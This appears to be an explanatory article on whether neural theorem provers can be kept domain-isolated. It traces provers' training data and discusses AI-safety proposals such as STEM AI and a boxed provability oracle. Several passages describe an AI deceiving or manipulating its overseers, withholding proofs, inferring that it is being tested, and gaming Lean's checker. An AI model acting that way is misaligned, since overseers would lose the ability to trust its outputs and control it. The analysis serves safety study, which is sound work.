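# Theorem provers built on internet-pretrained language models and the loss of domain isolation

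## What domain isolation means for a theorem prover

A theorem prover is a computer program that searches for proofs of mathematical statements. Most recent provers use a neural network to guide the search and write their proofs in a formal language that a separate program can check. A prover is domain-isolated if its training and inputs contain information about mathematics and as little as possible about anything else, including people, computers and its own situation as an AI system under test. The idea has interested some AI safety researchers because a system that was strong at mathematics but ignorant of people would have a hard time deceiving them. Mathematics seemed a good place to try it because a program can work on problems about prime numbers without knowing anything about human affairs.

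Practice has since moved away from domain isolation. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a small prover trained from scratch, meaning from random starting weights, and notes that the stronger provers available for download start from large pretrained language models. Can anyone still build a prover trained only on mathematics under current practice? How much weaker would it be, and how much computing and money would it take?

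### Formal proofs and the kernel

An ordinary mathematical proof is written in prose for a reader who knows the subject and can fill in the steps that the writer skipped. A formal proof includes every step, and each statement follows from axioms or earlier statements by one of a fixed list of rules. Checking it therefore requires no insight, and a computer can do it. Mathematicians write formal proofs with software called proof assistants, such as Lean, Isabelle and Metamath.

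Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, introduce Lean with the fact that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. One way to prove it is this:

```lean
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [← Nat.add_assoc, ih]
```

The first line names the theorem and states it. It needs a proof because Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number, which makes n + 0 = n true by definition but not 0 + n = n. Everything after `by` is the proof, a series of commands called tactics. Lean keeps a list of goals, the things that remain to prove, and each tactic either closes the current goal or turns it into simpler ones. The only goal at the start is 0 + n = n. The tactic `induction` replaces it with two goals, 0 + 0 = 0 and 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1, and for the second Lean supplies the assumption `ih` that 0 +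 k = k. `rfl` closes the first goal because both sides compute to the same value. For the second, `rw` regroups the left side as (0 + k) + 1 and then uses `ih` to replace 0 + k with k, which makes the two sides match. No goals remain, so the proof is complete.

Tactics are a convenience for whoever writes the proof. Lean uses them to build what *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes as a proof term, a data structure that holds the whole argument from the axioms to the conclusion. In Lean, a statement is a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has the right type. The kernel, a small program inside Lean, does this check. Tactics can be large and faulty programs, but the kernel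 rejects any bad term they build.

Machine checking works even on proofs too long for any human to read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled, that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that two independently written kernels accepted the full proof. The extra kernels matter because Lean, like any other software, has had bugs. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

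A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement expresses the intended theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions: the formal statement has to be the real Riemann hypothesis, the code has to compile, it has to prove that statement and no other, and the proof has to be valid. The communities relied on human experts for the first condition. These experts had vetted the statement in Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics in Lean.

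Alpöge found the proof with Claude, a general model, that is, a language model trained on broad internet text and intended for many uses. The kernels give the same result for a term whether a student, a small specialised network or a general model produced it, which is a large part of their appeal to mathematicians. For the same reason, a checked proof is evidence about the theorem but not about what other knowledge the prover contains.

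### How a neural prover finds a proof

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. No algorithm can decide every statement in a sufficiently expressive formal system, as Yang and colleagues point out, so a prover has to guess. Neural networks are good at guessing tactics.

AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that Hubert and colleagues describe, has a typical design. Its 3-billion-parameter network takes as input the current state of the proof, the same hypotheses and goals that Lean displays to a human user. It outputs a list of tactics to try and an estimate of how long the rest of the proof will be. A search program then runs the suggested tactics in Lean. Each one that works produces a new state, which goes back to the network. The attempts form a tree, and the search spends more computing time on the more promising branches. When a tactic splits a goal in two, as `induction`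 did above, the search has to prove both parts. It ends when it has a complete proof or runs out of time. Lean rejects invalid tactics, so they waste some computing time but do no other harm.

Other provers write a whole proof and then submit it for checking. Kripner and Straka, whose own NanoProof works step by step, observe that this format lets people use a frontier language model without adapting it. Step-by-step search like theirs first needs specially prepared proof data, a close link to the proof assistant and a good deal of search software. This difference in convenience probably explains some of the shift toward general models.

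Provers of either kind usually learn in stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses most of the text and teaches the network to predict the next token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. Hubert and colleagues pretrained AlphaProof's network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text to give it a broad grasp of logical structure, programming syntax and mathematical language before training it on the much smaller supply of formal proofs. Fine-tuning continues the training on narrower examples. AlphaProof's network learned Lean's syntax and the habits of expert users from some 300,000 pairs, each a proof state and the tactic that a human author in Mathlib had used there.

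Reinforcement learning replaces the human examples with trial and error. The prover attempts statements, Lean checks the attempts, and the results go back into training, so the prover can go beyond imitation. This requires a vast supply of statements. DeepMind's team took about a million problems in ordinary language and used autoformalization, translation by a model into a formal language, to turn them into around 80 million formal ones. Mistranslated problems were still usable because the prover could try to prove or disprove them. NanoProof follows the same sequence at a far smaller scale, with 10 billion tokens of text about mathematics and code, 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib and 96,967 autoformalized statements.

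Knowledge of the world can enter a prover at every stage of training, but by far the most enters in pretraining. If a team builds a specialist prover from a general pretrained model (the base model), the prover starts with everything the base model absorbed from the internet. Fine-tuning then rewards correct tactics but does not aim to remove the rest. In reinforcement learning, the reward comes from Lean and carries no information about people. The problem statements may carry some, since people wrote the original problems, and in AlphaProof's case a version of Gemini, Google's general model, translated them.

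### Training, inputs and outputs

A theorem prover may be called isolated because of limits on what it was trained on, what it receives while it runs, or what it can send out. Limiting one of these does not necessarily limit the others.

Isolation in training is a matter of degree, because people wrote nearly all the mathematics available for training. A forum thread about an integral may also contain names, dates and a complaint about an exam. A formal library contains much less of this, though its files still include their authors' names. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that even abstract puzzles hold some information about the people who designed them. So no prover trained on human sources literally knows only mathematics, and the practical question is how much else it learned.

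Inputs vary just as widely. AlphaProof's network works from the proof state. COPRA, a system that Yang and colleagues describe, prompts a general model with error messages from the proof assistant, lemmas retrieved from a library, a record of its failed steps and, optionally, a proof in ordinary language. A prover with access to a file system or a web browser receives far more, and could find information at run time that its designers had kept out of its training.

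The most restricted output is a single bit that records whether the prover found a proof. A full formal proof can carry much more, because Lean is a programming language and a file that contains a proof can also contain code that runs when someone compiles it. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore checked the Riemann proof on an inert export, a bare record of the proof that malicious code in the source files could not affect. The software around the kernel can also fail. Kripner and Straka found invalid proofs that the tool connecting their prover to Lean had accepted, and they verify every proof again as standalone Lean code.

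A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment with no network connection and few files. It limits a model's inputs and outputs but does not change its training. Suppose an engineer puts a general model in a sandbox, shows it only Lean goals and releases only checked proofs. The model's weights still hold whatever it learned about psychology, computer security and AI laboratories. The reverse case is a prover trained only on mathematics and then connected to the web.

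An engineer can establish what goes into and out of a machine by inspecting it, but establishing what a model learned requires reconstructing its history, which may lead back to a base model from another company. Kripner and Straka discuss provers that start from Qwen2.5, a general model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Outsiders cannot audit its pretraining text because its developers have not disclosed it. Kripner and Straka worry that benchmark problems may have leaked into that text, but the lack of disclosure also keeps outsiders from checking what the text taught the model about people.

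### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) presents isolation in training as a safety plan in its own right. Evan Hubinger was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. The plan, called "STEM AI", is to train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics, and to use transparency tools, which inspect what a network computes internally, to make sure that its reasoning stays within those subjects. Hubinger uses "sandbox" to mean this limited range of subjects, not a closed-off computer. Following Kumar and Garrabrant, he argues that a model without complex models of human behaviour would be much less able to trick people.

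One of the four criteria Hubinger uses to judge every plan in the overview is outer alignment, which means that people would like the result if a model pursued the objective of its training. STEM AI probably fails this criterion, because Hubinger expects that in the limit the best problem-solvers would have convergent instrumental goals (aims that serve almost any purpose, such as gaining resources) and that these would put them at odds with humans. An interest in pure mathematics would not prevent this, since a prover with more computers can prove more theorems.

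Inner alignment is the question of whether training produces a model that pursues the objective it was trained on, and most of Hubinger's hope for STEM AI lies here. If the model never reasons about anything outside its permitted subjects, the bad behaviour expected in the limit may never arise in practice. But such a model could still create other models that reason about forbidden subjects. Hubinger sees two ways to deal with this. One is to prevent all mesa-optimization, which is optimization that the trained model itself carries out toward some goal. The other is to ensure that any such optimization is myopic, meaning that the model measures its output against a fixed standard and ignores the output's later consequences. The absence of human models might make either condition easier to enforce, because a network that models agents is more likely to become an agent.

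A training method is competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead. In 2020 it was an open question whether domain isolation met this standard, and Hubinger thought the answer would depend on how hard scientific problems proved for machine learning compared with domains such as language. Theorem proving has since turned out to be hard to separate from language, because the strongest provers owe their strength to language models. A team that isolates its prover now has to do without the general pretraining that its competitors use.

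Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI for. Hubinger counts this among the plan's biggest problems but offers a partial counterargument. Solving purely technical problems such as protein folding and nanotechnology could cure major illnesses and bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. The more serious problem is that STEM AI could not help with alignment research, since its safety comes from not thinking about humans at all, including how to align AI systems with them. It might even leave the world worse off by producing technology that makes powerful AI easier to build without improving our understanding of how to make it safe.

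Most of the economic case for STEM AI does not apply to a prover confined to mathematics, because proteins lie outside its domain. Such a prover should be much easier to isolate, though, than a model that learns medicine, which could hardly avoid reading about people. Hubinger's plan also includes transparency tools, which are meant to catch problems that restricting the training data does not prevent.

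### The Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle

An older line of thought focuses on the system's output. In AI safety, an "oracle" is a system that only answers questions, though Sarma and Hay (2017) note in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* that the word can also mean a module that other software queries for one narrow task. *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* examines the most restricted form of a superintelligent oracle. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote this unfinished dialogue with others for Arbital, a website of explanations, and its second half is little more than notes.

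Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, and Bob asks how much safer that is and what she will use it for. She suggests sealing it in a chamber on the Moon, inside three layers of simulation, with a single radio link and no information about its own hardware. Bob answers that it can still manipulate the human who reads its messages. When Alice proposes not telling it about humans, Bob thinks it may deduce a lot from its own code. She then suggests limiting its answers to a few bits, controlling their timing, and asking it which of two policies would be better for the world. Bob would not trust the answer, because it could steer the future toward a hostile AI.

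In Alice's last design, the AI outputs proofs of theorems chosen in advance, in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard system of axioms for mathematics. A verifier checks the proofs and outputs a 0 or a 1, after which thermite destroys it. Bob agrees that this system "might actually work" but adds that it is "now useless".

Alice's machine could know everything about human psychology without making this design less safe, because no false proof gets past the verifier and no message reaches a person. The machine can still withhold a proof, so a 0 can mean that no proof exists, that the machine failed to find one, or that it held one back. A comment on Arbital makes the related point that an AI that sometimes declines to answer can still cause trouble. The same discussion compares the oracle to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether some choice of ones and zeros satisfies a logical formula.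 A user can ask whether there is a solution that starts with 1, then ask about each following digit, and so recover the entire solution from one-bit answers. Limiting each answer to one bit is therefore much less restrictive when people ask many questions.

Bob calls the box useless because he doesn't think it would help save the world, by which he means protect it from other, more dangerous AI systems. When Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, he asks how the answer would do that. He grants that such a box would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but it would advance MIRI's own research by only a week or a month, because most of that work is thinking up the theorems. If the machine could also propose theorems, it would again have a rich channel for influencing the design of future AI. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *pivotal acts using an unaligned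 agi*, extends the one-bit arrangement to any problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems where a computer can efficiently confirm a "yes" when given a suitable certificate. The post says such a device could be quite powerful. It would give safe answers to many more questions, but people would still need to know which questions to ask.

Mathematicians have a different objection, because they want to see the proof. A general model has since settled Alice's example with a proof that anyone can download, and the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that they looked forward to work explaining the new ideas in it. Alice's oracle would have destroyed those ideas and returned only a 1. A prover that mathematicians want to use has to output the proof, so it cannot have the safety of a one-bit channel, and its safety depends much more on what it learned in training.

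## Tracing what a prover was trained on

Nobody can read a prover's training history from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so the history has to come from documents: the developers' paper, the model card that comes with the download, the papers on any earlier models, and the dataset descriptions. Someone checking a prover for domain isolation traces its weights back to the oldest text they were trained on, then follows the later stages of training, and finally looks for other models that supplied data or other help.

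### Weights, base model and pretraining text

A prover's name can refer to several sets of weights with different training histories. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) presents two provers from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. The team made the larger one by fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general model. The smaller one began as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base, and the team fine-tuned it on proof attempts that the larger one had generated during reinforcement learning. Tracing what a prover was trained on therefore has to start from a specific set of weights. Neither AlphaProof's developer nor ByteDance, the Chinese company that built Seed-Prover, has released its prover's weights, so outsiders have only what the developers chose to write.

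A paper usually names the base model in a single sentence of its training section. That base may itself have been built from another model, so the trace is complete only when it reaches a model trained from random starting weights. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base from DeepSeekMath, which it had made from a coding model, which it had made from a general language model with 7 billion parameters. The prover's training therefore includes ordinary web text, although its name suggests that it learned proofs from the start.

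Some papers never name the model their prover started from. One is ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025), which introduces the prover as a large language model specialised in Lean. The geometry program in the same paper started from a pretrained model in ByteDance's Seed family, so the prover probably did too, but this is a guess. For *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), ByteDance continued training the first Seed-Prover, so its original base model can't be traced either.

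Most traces end at the base model's pretraining text, because companies that release a model's weights rarely publish the text it was trained on. A technical report may give the number of tokens and a rough description of the sources. That is enough to show that the model is general, but not whether its training text included, for example, papers about how researchers test AI systems for deception. The same information is then missing for every prover built on the model. Kripner and Straka looked at a group of open provers that use a fine-tuned language model to search for proofs step by step, and found that the developers had released at most the weights and the code to run them.

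Their own NanoProof is an exception, because anyone can download its pretraining text and search it for the names of AI companies or for arguments about consciousness. The text is the opening part of Nemotron-CC-Math-4+, a dataset published by the chip company Nvidia. It too comes from the internet, filtered for mathematics from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A thorough check would also cover the tokenizer, the fixed list of text fragments into which a model splits its input. NanoProof uses the tokenizer from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with extra entries for symbols that occur at least 1,000 times in Mathlib. OpenAI derived GPT-2's list from web pages, and it contains fragments of people's names and other everyday words. The tokenizer's effect is trivial compared with that of pretraining, but it shows that even a prover trained from scratch can contain parts taken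 from a general model.

A prover can be pretrained on a narrower corpus. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022) pretrained the prover in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* on the source files of mathematics papers from the preprint server arXiv. The filtered collection contained about 6 billion tokens. Such files normally include authors' names, affiliations and acknowledgements unless a filter removes them, but they contain far less about human life than a sample of the web.

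Between pretraining and fine-tuning there may be a stage of continued pretraining, in which developers resume next-token prediction on narrower text. Readers can easily be misled here, because the data for this stage may be open and purely technical when the base model's data is neither. Llemma, a language model for mathematics from 2023, is the standard example. Its developers published their whole training collection, about 55 billion tokens of scientific papers, mathematical web pages and code. But they started from Code Llama, which Meta built from Llama 2, a general model whose pretraining text has not been released. A reader who looked only at the published collection would think Llemma was trained only on mathematics and code. The opposite mistake is to count a stage that was not used in the final model. Kripner and Straka tried training NanoProof further on 64 million tokens of Lean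 code from GitHub, saw no improvement, and left the stage out.

### Fine-tuning data, problems and helper models

Fine-tuning data are easier to trace, since developers usually name the library and count the examples. For Lean, Lample and colleagues extracted 144,000 goal-tactic pairs from 24,000 Mathlib theorems. For Metamath, whose proofs consist of much smaller steps, they extracted about a million pairs. Training examples like these contain almost no information about people.

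The provers of 2025 also learned from long passages of English reasoning written by general models. Ren and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-V3 to think a problem through in ordinary language and then outline the proof in Lean, with each intermediate claim followed by `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A small prover filled the gaps one at a time. If it filled them all on a problem that it could not solve in one go, the team joined the completed proof to DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to make a training example. They collected hundreds of these. The team behind Kimina-Prover, another open prover of 2025, instead started with finished proofs and had general models write the reasoning that might have led to them.

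Training one model on the output of another is called distillation. *Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici et al., 2025) describes the DeepSeek, Kimina, Goedel and Seed provers as distilled from frontier language models. That is fair, but DeepSeek's prover inherits more from its base model than from distillation. A few hundred worked examples can teach a style of reasoning, whereas the weights of DeepSeek-V3-Base contain everything that model learned before it was shown a theorem in Lean.

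The next step is to establish where the problems used in reinforcement learning came from and what the prompts contained. Lample and colleagues used statements from Mathlib and a small set of competition-style exercises, all of which outsiders can inspect. ByteDance combined public datasets with problems it formalised in-house. For Seed-Prover 1.5, these included problems from textbooks in the *Graduate Texts in Mathematics* series, and outsiders cannot inspect the formalised versions. During reinforcement learning, Seed-Prover's prompts included a random mixture of hints and proofs in ordinary language, summaries of its earlier attempts, and error messages from Lean, so it trained on English throughout.

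The last item, other models in the pipeline, takes the most reading because papers mention them in scattered places. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe what they say is the strongest prover with downloadable weights. They fine-tuned it from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and at least five more models helped to produce its training data. Goedel-Autoformaliser-v2 translated problems into Lean and Goedel-Prover-V2 proved them. Two Qwen3 models wrote simpler versions of the problems that had failed. Qwen3.6-27B wrote new variants of competition problems and later rewrote every statement in the collection in five ways. The paper also mentions GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but they were used only to build and check a test set, not in training.

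A prover can also use helper models while it runs. *Gödel's Poetry* (Davis, 2025) describes a system in which Goedel-Prover-V2 writes the proofs. If the prover fails, GPT-5 drafts an outline with smaller claims for it to prove, and a Qwen3 model checks that each translated problem still means what the original did. Users can change all of these default models, so tracing the system's history requires checking its configuration file as well as any papers.

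These contributions differ greatly in how much information they can pass to the prover. A model that supplies the starting weights passes on all its knowledge. A model that writes English reasoning passes on whatever ends up in the text, while one that translates problems passes on formal statements, which can contain little besides mathematics. A model that accepts or rejects examples affects the prover only through which examples it keeps. When time is short, it therefore makes sense to trace the base model's training data first, even if the rest of the pipeline goes unexamined.

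### Four kinds of prover

The table sorts provers by the most general text that shaped their weights.

| Kind | Prover | Starting weights | Later training data | Other models involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal data only | Holophrasm (2016) | Random | Metamath's library of human proofs | None |
| Formal data only | DeepHOL, the prover in HOList (2019) | Random | HOL Light's library of human proofs | None |
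| Code and mathematical text | HyperTree Proof Search (2022) | Random, then 6 billion tokens of mathematics papers | Mathlib or Metamath proofs; the prover's own proofs | None |
| Code and mathematical text | AlphaProof (2024) | Random, then 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics (exact sources undisclosed) | 300,000 Mathlib steps; the prover's own proofs | Gemini translated problems and proposed answers |
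| Code and mathematical text | NanoProof (2026) | Random, then 10 billion tokens of web pages about mathematics | 258,000 Mathlib steps; the prover's own proofs | Models translated problems |
| Fine-tuned general model | GPT-f (2020) | An OpenAI language model pretrained on web text | Metamath proofs; the prover's own proofs | None |
| Fine-tuned general model | Llemma (2023) | Code Llama, made from Llama 2 | Papers, mathematical web pages and code | None |
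| Fine-tuned general model | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) | DeepSeek-V3-Base (text undisclosed) | Lean proofs and English reasoning | DeepSeek-V3 wrote outlines and reasoning |
| Fine-tuned general model | Kimina-Prover (2025) | Qwen2.5 (text undisclosed) | Lean proofs and English reasoning | General models wrote reasoning |
| Fine-tuned general model | Goedel-Prover-V2 (2025) | Qwen3 (text undisclosed) | Lean proofs, with corrections after Lean's error messages | Language models wrote problems |
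| Fine-tuned general model | Seed-Prover and Seed-Prover 1.5 (2025) | Undisclosed, probably a ByteDance Seed model | Public and in-house formal problems | General Seed models proposed answers and wrote English proofs |
| Fine-tuned general model | Pythagoras-Prover (2026) | A Qwen model (text undisclosed) | About 2 million formal problems with proofs | Goedel and Qwen models wrote most of the data |
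| General model used directly | Ax-Prover (2025) | General models such as Claude | None | The same models in several roles |
| General model used directly | Proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis (2026) | Claude (text undisclosed) | None known | Many copies of Claude on the Fermat proof |

The provers that learned from formal data alone are all old and small. Holophrasm, which Kripner and Straka credit as the first neural prover to work step by step with feedback from the proof assistant, was trained once on existing Metamath proofs and did not learn from its own proof attempts. Lample and colleagues describe DeepHOL, which worked in the proof assistant HOL Light, as a classifier that picks from a restricted set of tactics and arguments. Such a network cannot produce English sentences and was not trained on any. DeepHOL is about as close to full domain isolation as any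 neural prover has come.

GPT-f belongs with the fine-tuned general models, although OpenAI built it solely to prove theorems and its 770 million parameters are tiny by present standards. Its pretraining began with general web text, followed in the best version by mathematical pages and code. Two years later, HyperTree Proof Search went back to narrower text and reported that pretraining on mathematics papers alone worked better than mixing in code or web pages.

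NanoProof's row includes a caveat about training from scratch. The prover's weights do not derive from a general model, but its practice problems come from NuminaMath-LEAN, a collection released by the Kimina project, and most of them are competition problems formalised by machine. Kripner and Straka could not easily have avoided this, because people have formalised too few problems by hand to give a prover enough practice.

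### AlphaProof

AlphaProof is the hardest of these systems to trace. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes it as a pretrained language model coupled to AlphaZero, the algorithm that learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play. According to the same announcement, a fine-tuned Gemini model translated AlphaProof's training problems, so a reader could easily conclude that the pretrained language model was Gemini too.

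The supplement to the paper by Hubert and colleagues shows that the prover's own network had a separate pretraining run. The network has 18 layers that process the input and 24 that generate the output. Pretraining on its 300 billion tokens lasted 3 million steps, each on a batch of 4,096 sequences of up to 1,024 input tokens and 256 output tokens. The total capacity was nearly 16 trillion tokens, so if the sequences were mostly full, the network went through its text about fifty times. A stray remark in a code comment would then have been repeated just as often, which matters for isolation because language models are much more likely to memorise text repeated many times in training.

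The supplement gives the size of the pretraining text but not its sources. "Code and mathematics" is also a broader category than it sounds. It includes the comments, documentation, licences and messages that programmers write, and code itself teaches a model how computers, networks and file systems work. A fully isolated prover should know little about computers, so AlphaProof is less isolated in this respect than HyperTree Proof Search, although both were trained on far narrower data than a model trained on the general web.

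The prover was fine-tuned on Mathlib for only 500 steps, then trained with reinforcement learning for a million. During reinforcement learning, a tenth of the data still came from Mathlib, and the rest came from the prover's own proofs and disproofs. It tried to disprove statements half of the time. By the end, its style was far from that of the human-written proofs it had learned from. In one published proof it named a variable `and`, and in several it put long chains of reasoning on a single unreadable line. This shows that reinforcement learning changed how the network wrote Lean, but not that it erased anything from pretraining.

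Gemini produced the 80 million formal statements that made up nearly all of AlphaProof's practice problems, but AlphaProof's network takes only the proof state as input. Gemini could influence which mathematics appeared there, how hard it was and what the hypotheses were called, but little of its information about people could reach AlphaProof this way.

Gemini had a more direct part in the result that made AlphaProof famous. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. Several problems asked contestants to find something, and a Lean theorem has to state the answer before anyone can prove it. Problem 2, for example, asked for all pairs of positive integers with a certain property, and the formal statement that AlphaProof proved already contained the only such pair, (1, 1). *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025) is an online thread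 for questions about the AlphaProof paper, in which a reader quotes the paper's account of where the answers came from. The team gave the public version of Gemini 1.5 Pro some hand-written examples and let it run Python code. It generated hundreds of candidates, which included the correct answer for all four problems that needed one.

AlphaProof's training also continued during the contest. Google DeepMind reports that the system generated variations on the contest problems and learned from its proofs of them until it could prove the originals. The supplement lists separate settings for this stage, including up to 2.5 million further training steps. The network that finished a hard problem therefore differed from the one that started it, so a record of AlphaProof's training that stopped before the contest would be incomplete.

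So the prover's weights were trained on code and mathematical text, but the system could not have entered the Olympiad without a general model or a person to guess the answers. That dependence would be easy to remove, because a mathematician who asks for a proof of a definite statement has already supplied what Gemini supplied in the contest. The 80 million training statements would be much harder to replace.

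### General models with Lean tools

Ax-Prover involves no training. Breen and colleagues, most of them at Axiomatic AI, take a general model such as Claude or GPT and connect it to Lean through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface that lets a model call outside software. The model plays three roles under different instructions. As orchestrator, it receives an unproved theorem, passes it to the prover and decides when to stop. As prover, it looks through the file for `sorry` placeholders, writes a plan in English, turns each step into a Lean claim ending in `sorry`, and then replaces the placeholders with tactics one by one. After each replacement, it checks Lean for errors and tries to repair them. As verifier, it compiles the finished file and passes it only if there are no errors and no `sorry` left. This separate check is useful because the prover sometimes ran out of steps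 or stopped early with errors still in the file.

None of the three earlier limits, on training, inputs and outputs, strictly applies here. The model was pretrained on internet text, and it can read and write files, run Lean code and query online search engines for theorems. Breen and colleagues regard these as strengths, and for a working mathematician they are. In one of their case studies, a cryptography researcher used Ax-Prover on a laptop to check a recent result. The check took two days and exposed a gap in the original argument.

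By 2026 this had become an ordinary way to prove theorems. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, on 341 problems in advanced mathematics. About 61% of the agent's tool calls went to the Lean services that came with the benchmark. The rest were for reading, searching and editing files, as on any software project. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) compares provers on statements about program correctness. Numina-Lean-Agent, a wrapper around Claude Code, solved more of them than the specially trained prover Aristotle.

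A sandbox can easily restrict such an agent's environment, but it doesn't change the model's training. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol prove 60 theorems in Lean, several times each. The model could search local files, run commands and compile its attempts, but it had no internet access and could not start other agents. Automatic checks rejected any submission that tried to get around Lean's proof checker.

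Some of these arrangements still include specialist provers. *AIProver* (2026) describes a fine-tuned version of the model Leanstral that Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex can call. The general agent has written instructions on what to delegate, how to judge the Lean code it gets back, and when to break a problem into parts. Even a perfectly isolated specialist would add little safety here, because a general model would still read its output and decide what to do next.

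The two best-known machine-checked proofs of 2026 came from general models. In September, Anthropic published the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents under a single researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later. Anthropic does not publish Claude's pretraining text, so both proofs can be traced only as far as the name of the model.

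### When developers changed course, and why

Neural provers began using general text in 2020, with GPT-f, almost as soon as they began using large language models. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) traces the development of provers from GPT-f on Metamath to its successors in Lean, and then to open provers that kept the same reinforcement learning but used stronger base models. A team could still build a prover without starting from a general model, as HyperTree Proof Search (2022) and AlphaProof (2024) show. By 2025, every leading prover with a known base had started from a general model. Specialized prover models began to look optional in late 2025, when Ax-Prover and similar systems appeared.

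Google's entries at the Olympiad changed in the same way. In 2024 it used AlphaProof, and in 2025 it used Gemini, which wrote its proofs in ordinary language without Lean. A reader in Wieser's thread asked whether this meant AlphaProof's approach was lacking compared with a general model, but nobody answered.

Developers give the shortage of formal proofs as one reason for pretraining on general text. Lample and colleagues point out that pretraining can be critical when there are few examples to learn from, and Google DeepMind notes how little formal mathematics people have written compared with informal mathematics. The shortage supports pretraining on a large amount of text, but doesn't by itself support including text about subjects other than mathematics.

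Developers also built on general models because these had become good at informal mathematics. Ren and colleagues found in 2025 that DeepSeek-V3 could break a theorem into sensible steps and express them in Lean, even though general models still struggled to complete the proofs. ByteDance went further with Seed-Prover 1.5, in which one model, made from the general Doubao-Seed-1.6, writes a full proof in English, a second turns it into a Lean outline, and a third proves the pieces. This reason is the more serious challenge to an isolated prover, because planning a proof in words may depend on broad training in language.

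Breen and colleagues make the fullest case for abandoning specialist provers. These provers learn one version of Mathlib, but the library keeps changing. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released at the end of April 2025, still used a lemma name that Mathlib had deprecated in early March. Specialist provers may not work outside competition mathematics. Their training leaves them unable to use tools or talk with a human colleague, and running them takes expensive hardware and some expertise.

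The complaint about changing versions is well founded. A reader in Wieser's thread got an error when running one of AlphaProof's published proofs, apparently because a Lean tactic had since changed. The complaint about tools is weaker. Only a month after Breen and colleagues' paper, ByteDance presented Seed-Prover 1.5, a specialist prover trained through reinforcement learning to search Mathlib, run Python and test its lemmas in Lean, making up to 28 tool calls per attempt.

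Most of these reasons concern convenience and breadth, which matter much less to someone who wants isolation. A prover that cannot hold a conversation is a poor assistant, but it is close to what Hubinger proposes in the STEM AI plan. A team with enough money could also retrain its prover whenever Mathlib changed. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether small models with a good search can keep up with large general ones given equal computing power, and they released NanoProof partly so that others could find out.

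## Testing what a fine-tuned prover still knows about the world

A prover's training history shows what text its network was trained on, but not how much of that knowledge the network can still use after long training on Lean proofs. Relevant experiments suggest that much of the earlier knowledge remains, and that proof training mostly makes it harder to access.

### What a general base model absorbs

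During pretraining, a network learns to predict text of every kind, and storing facts helps it do so. Storing the location of the European Court of Justice improves its predictions on news articles that mention the court, and learning how people flatter, bargain and take offence improves its predictions on novels and forum arguments. Such text makes up much of the web, so a general base model ends up with a great deal of information about particular people and institutions, and a fairly good human model.

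A language model pretrained on internet text also learns how computers and networks work, from manuals, bug reports and security advisories that describe file permissions, network protocols and the mistakes that let intruders in.

A smaller body of text describes AI systems: papers on how developers train language models, lists of benchmarks, published conversations with chatbots, and arguments about whether a model might behave well only while someone is watching. A model trained on this text has the information it would need for situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances.

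A prover gets some clues about its circumstances, though fewer than a chatbot does. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) prints a training example for a prover whose theorem is named `imo_1959_p1`. A network trained only on Lean can learn that names like this go with a certain style of problem, but one also trained on text about the International Mathematical Olympiad, and about researchers who score provers on old Olympiad problems, could infer that somebody is testing it.

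### Measuring situational awareness

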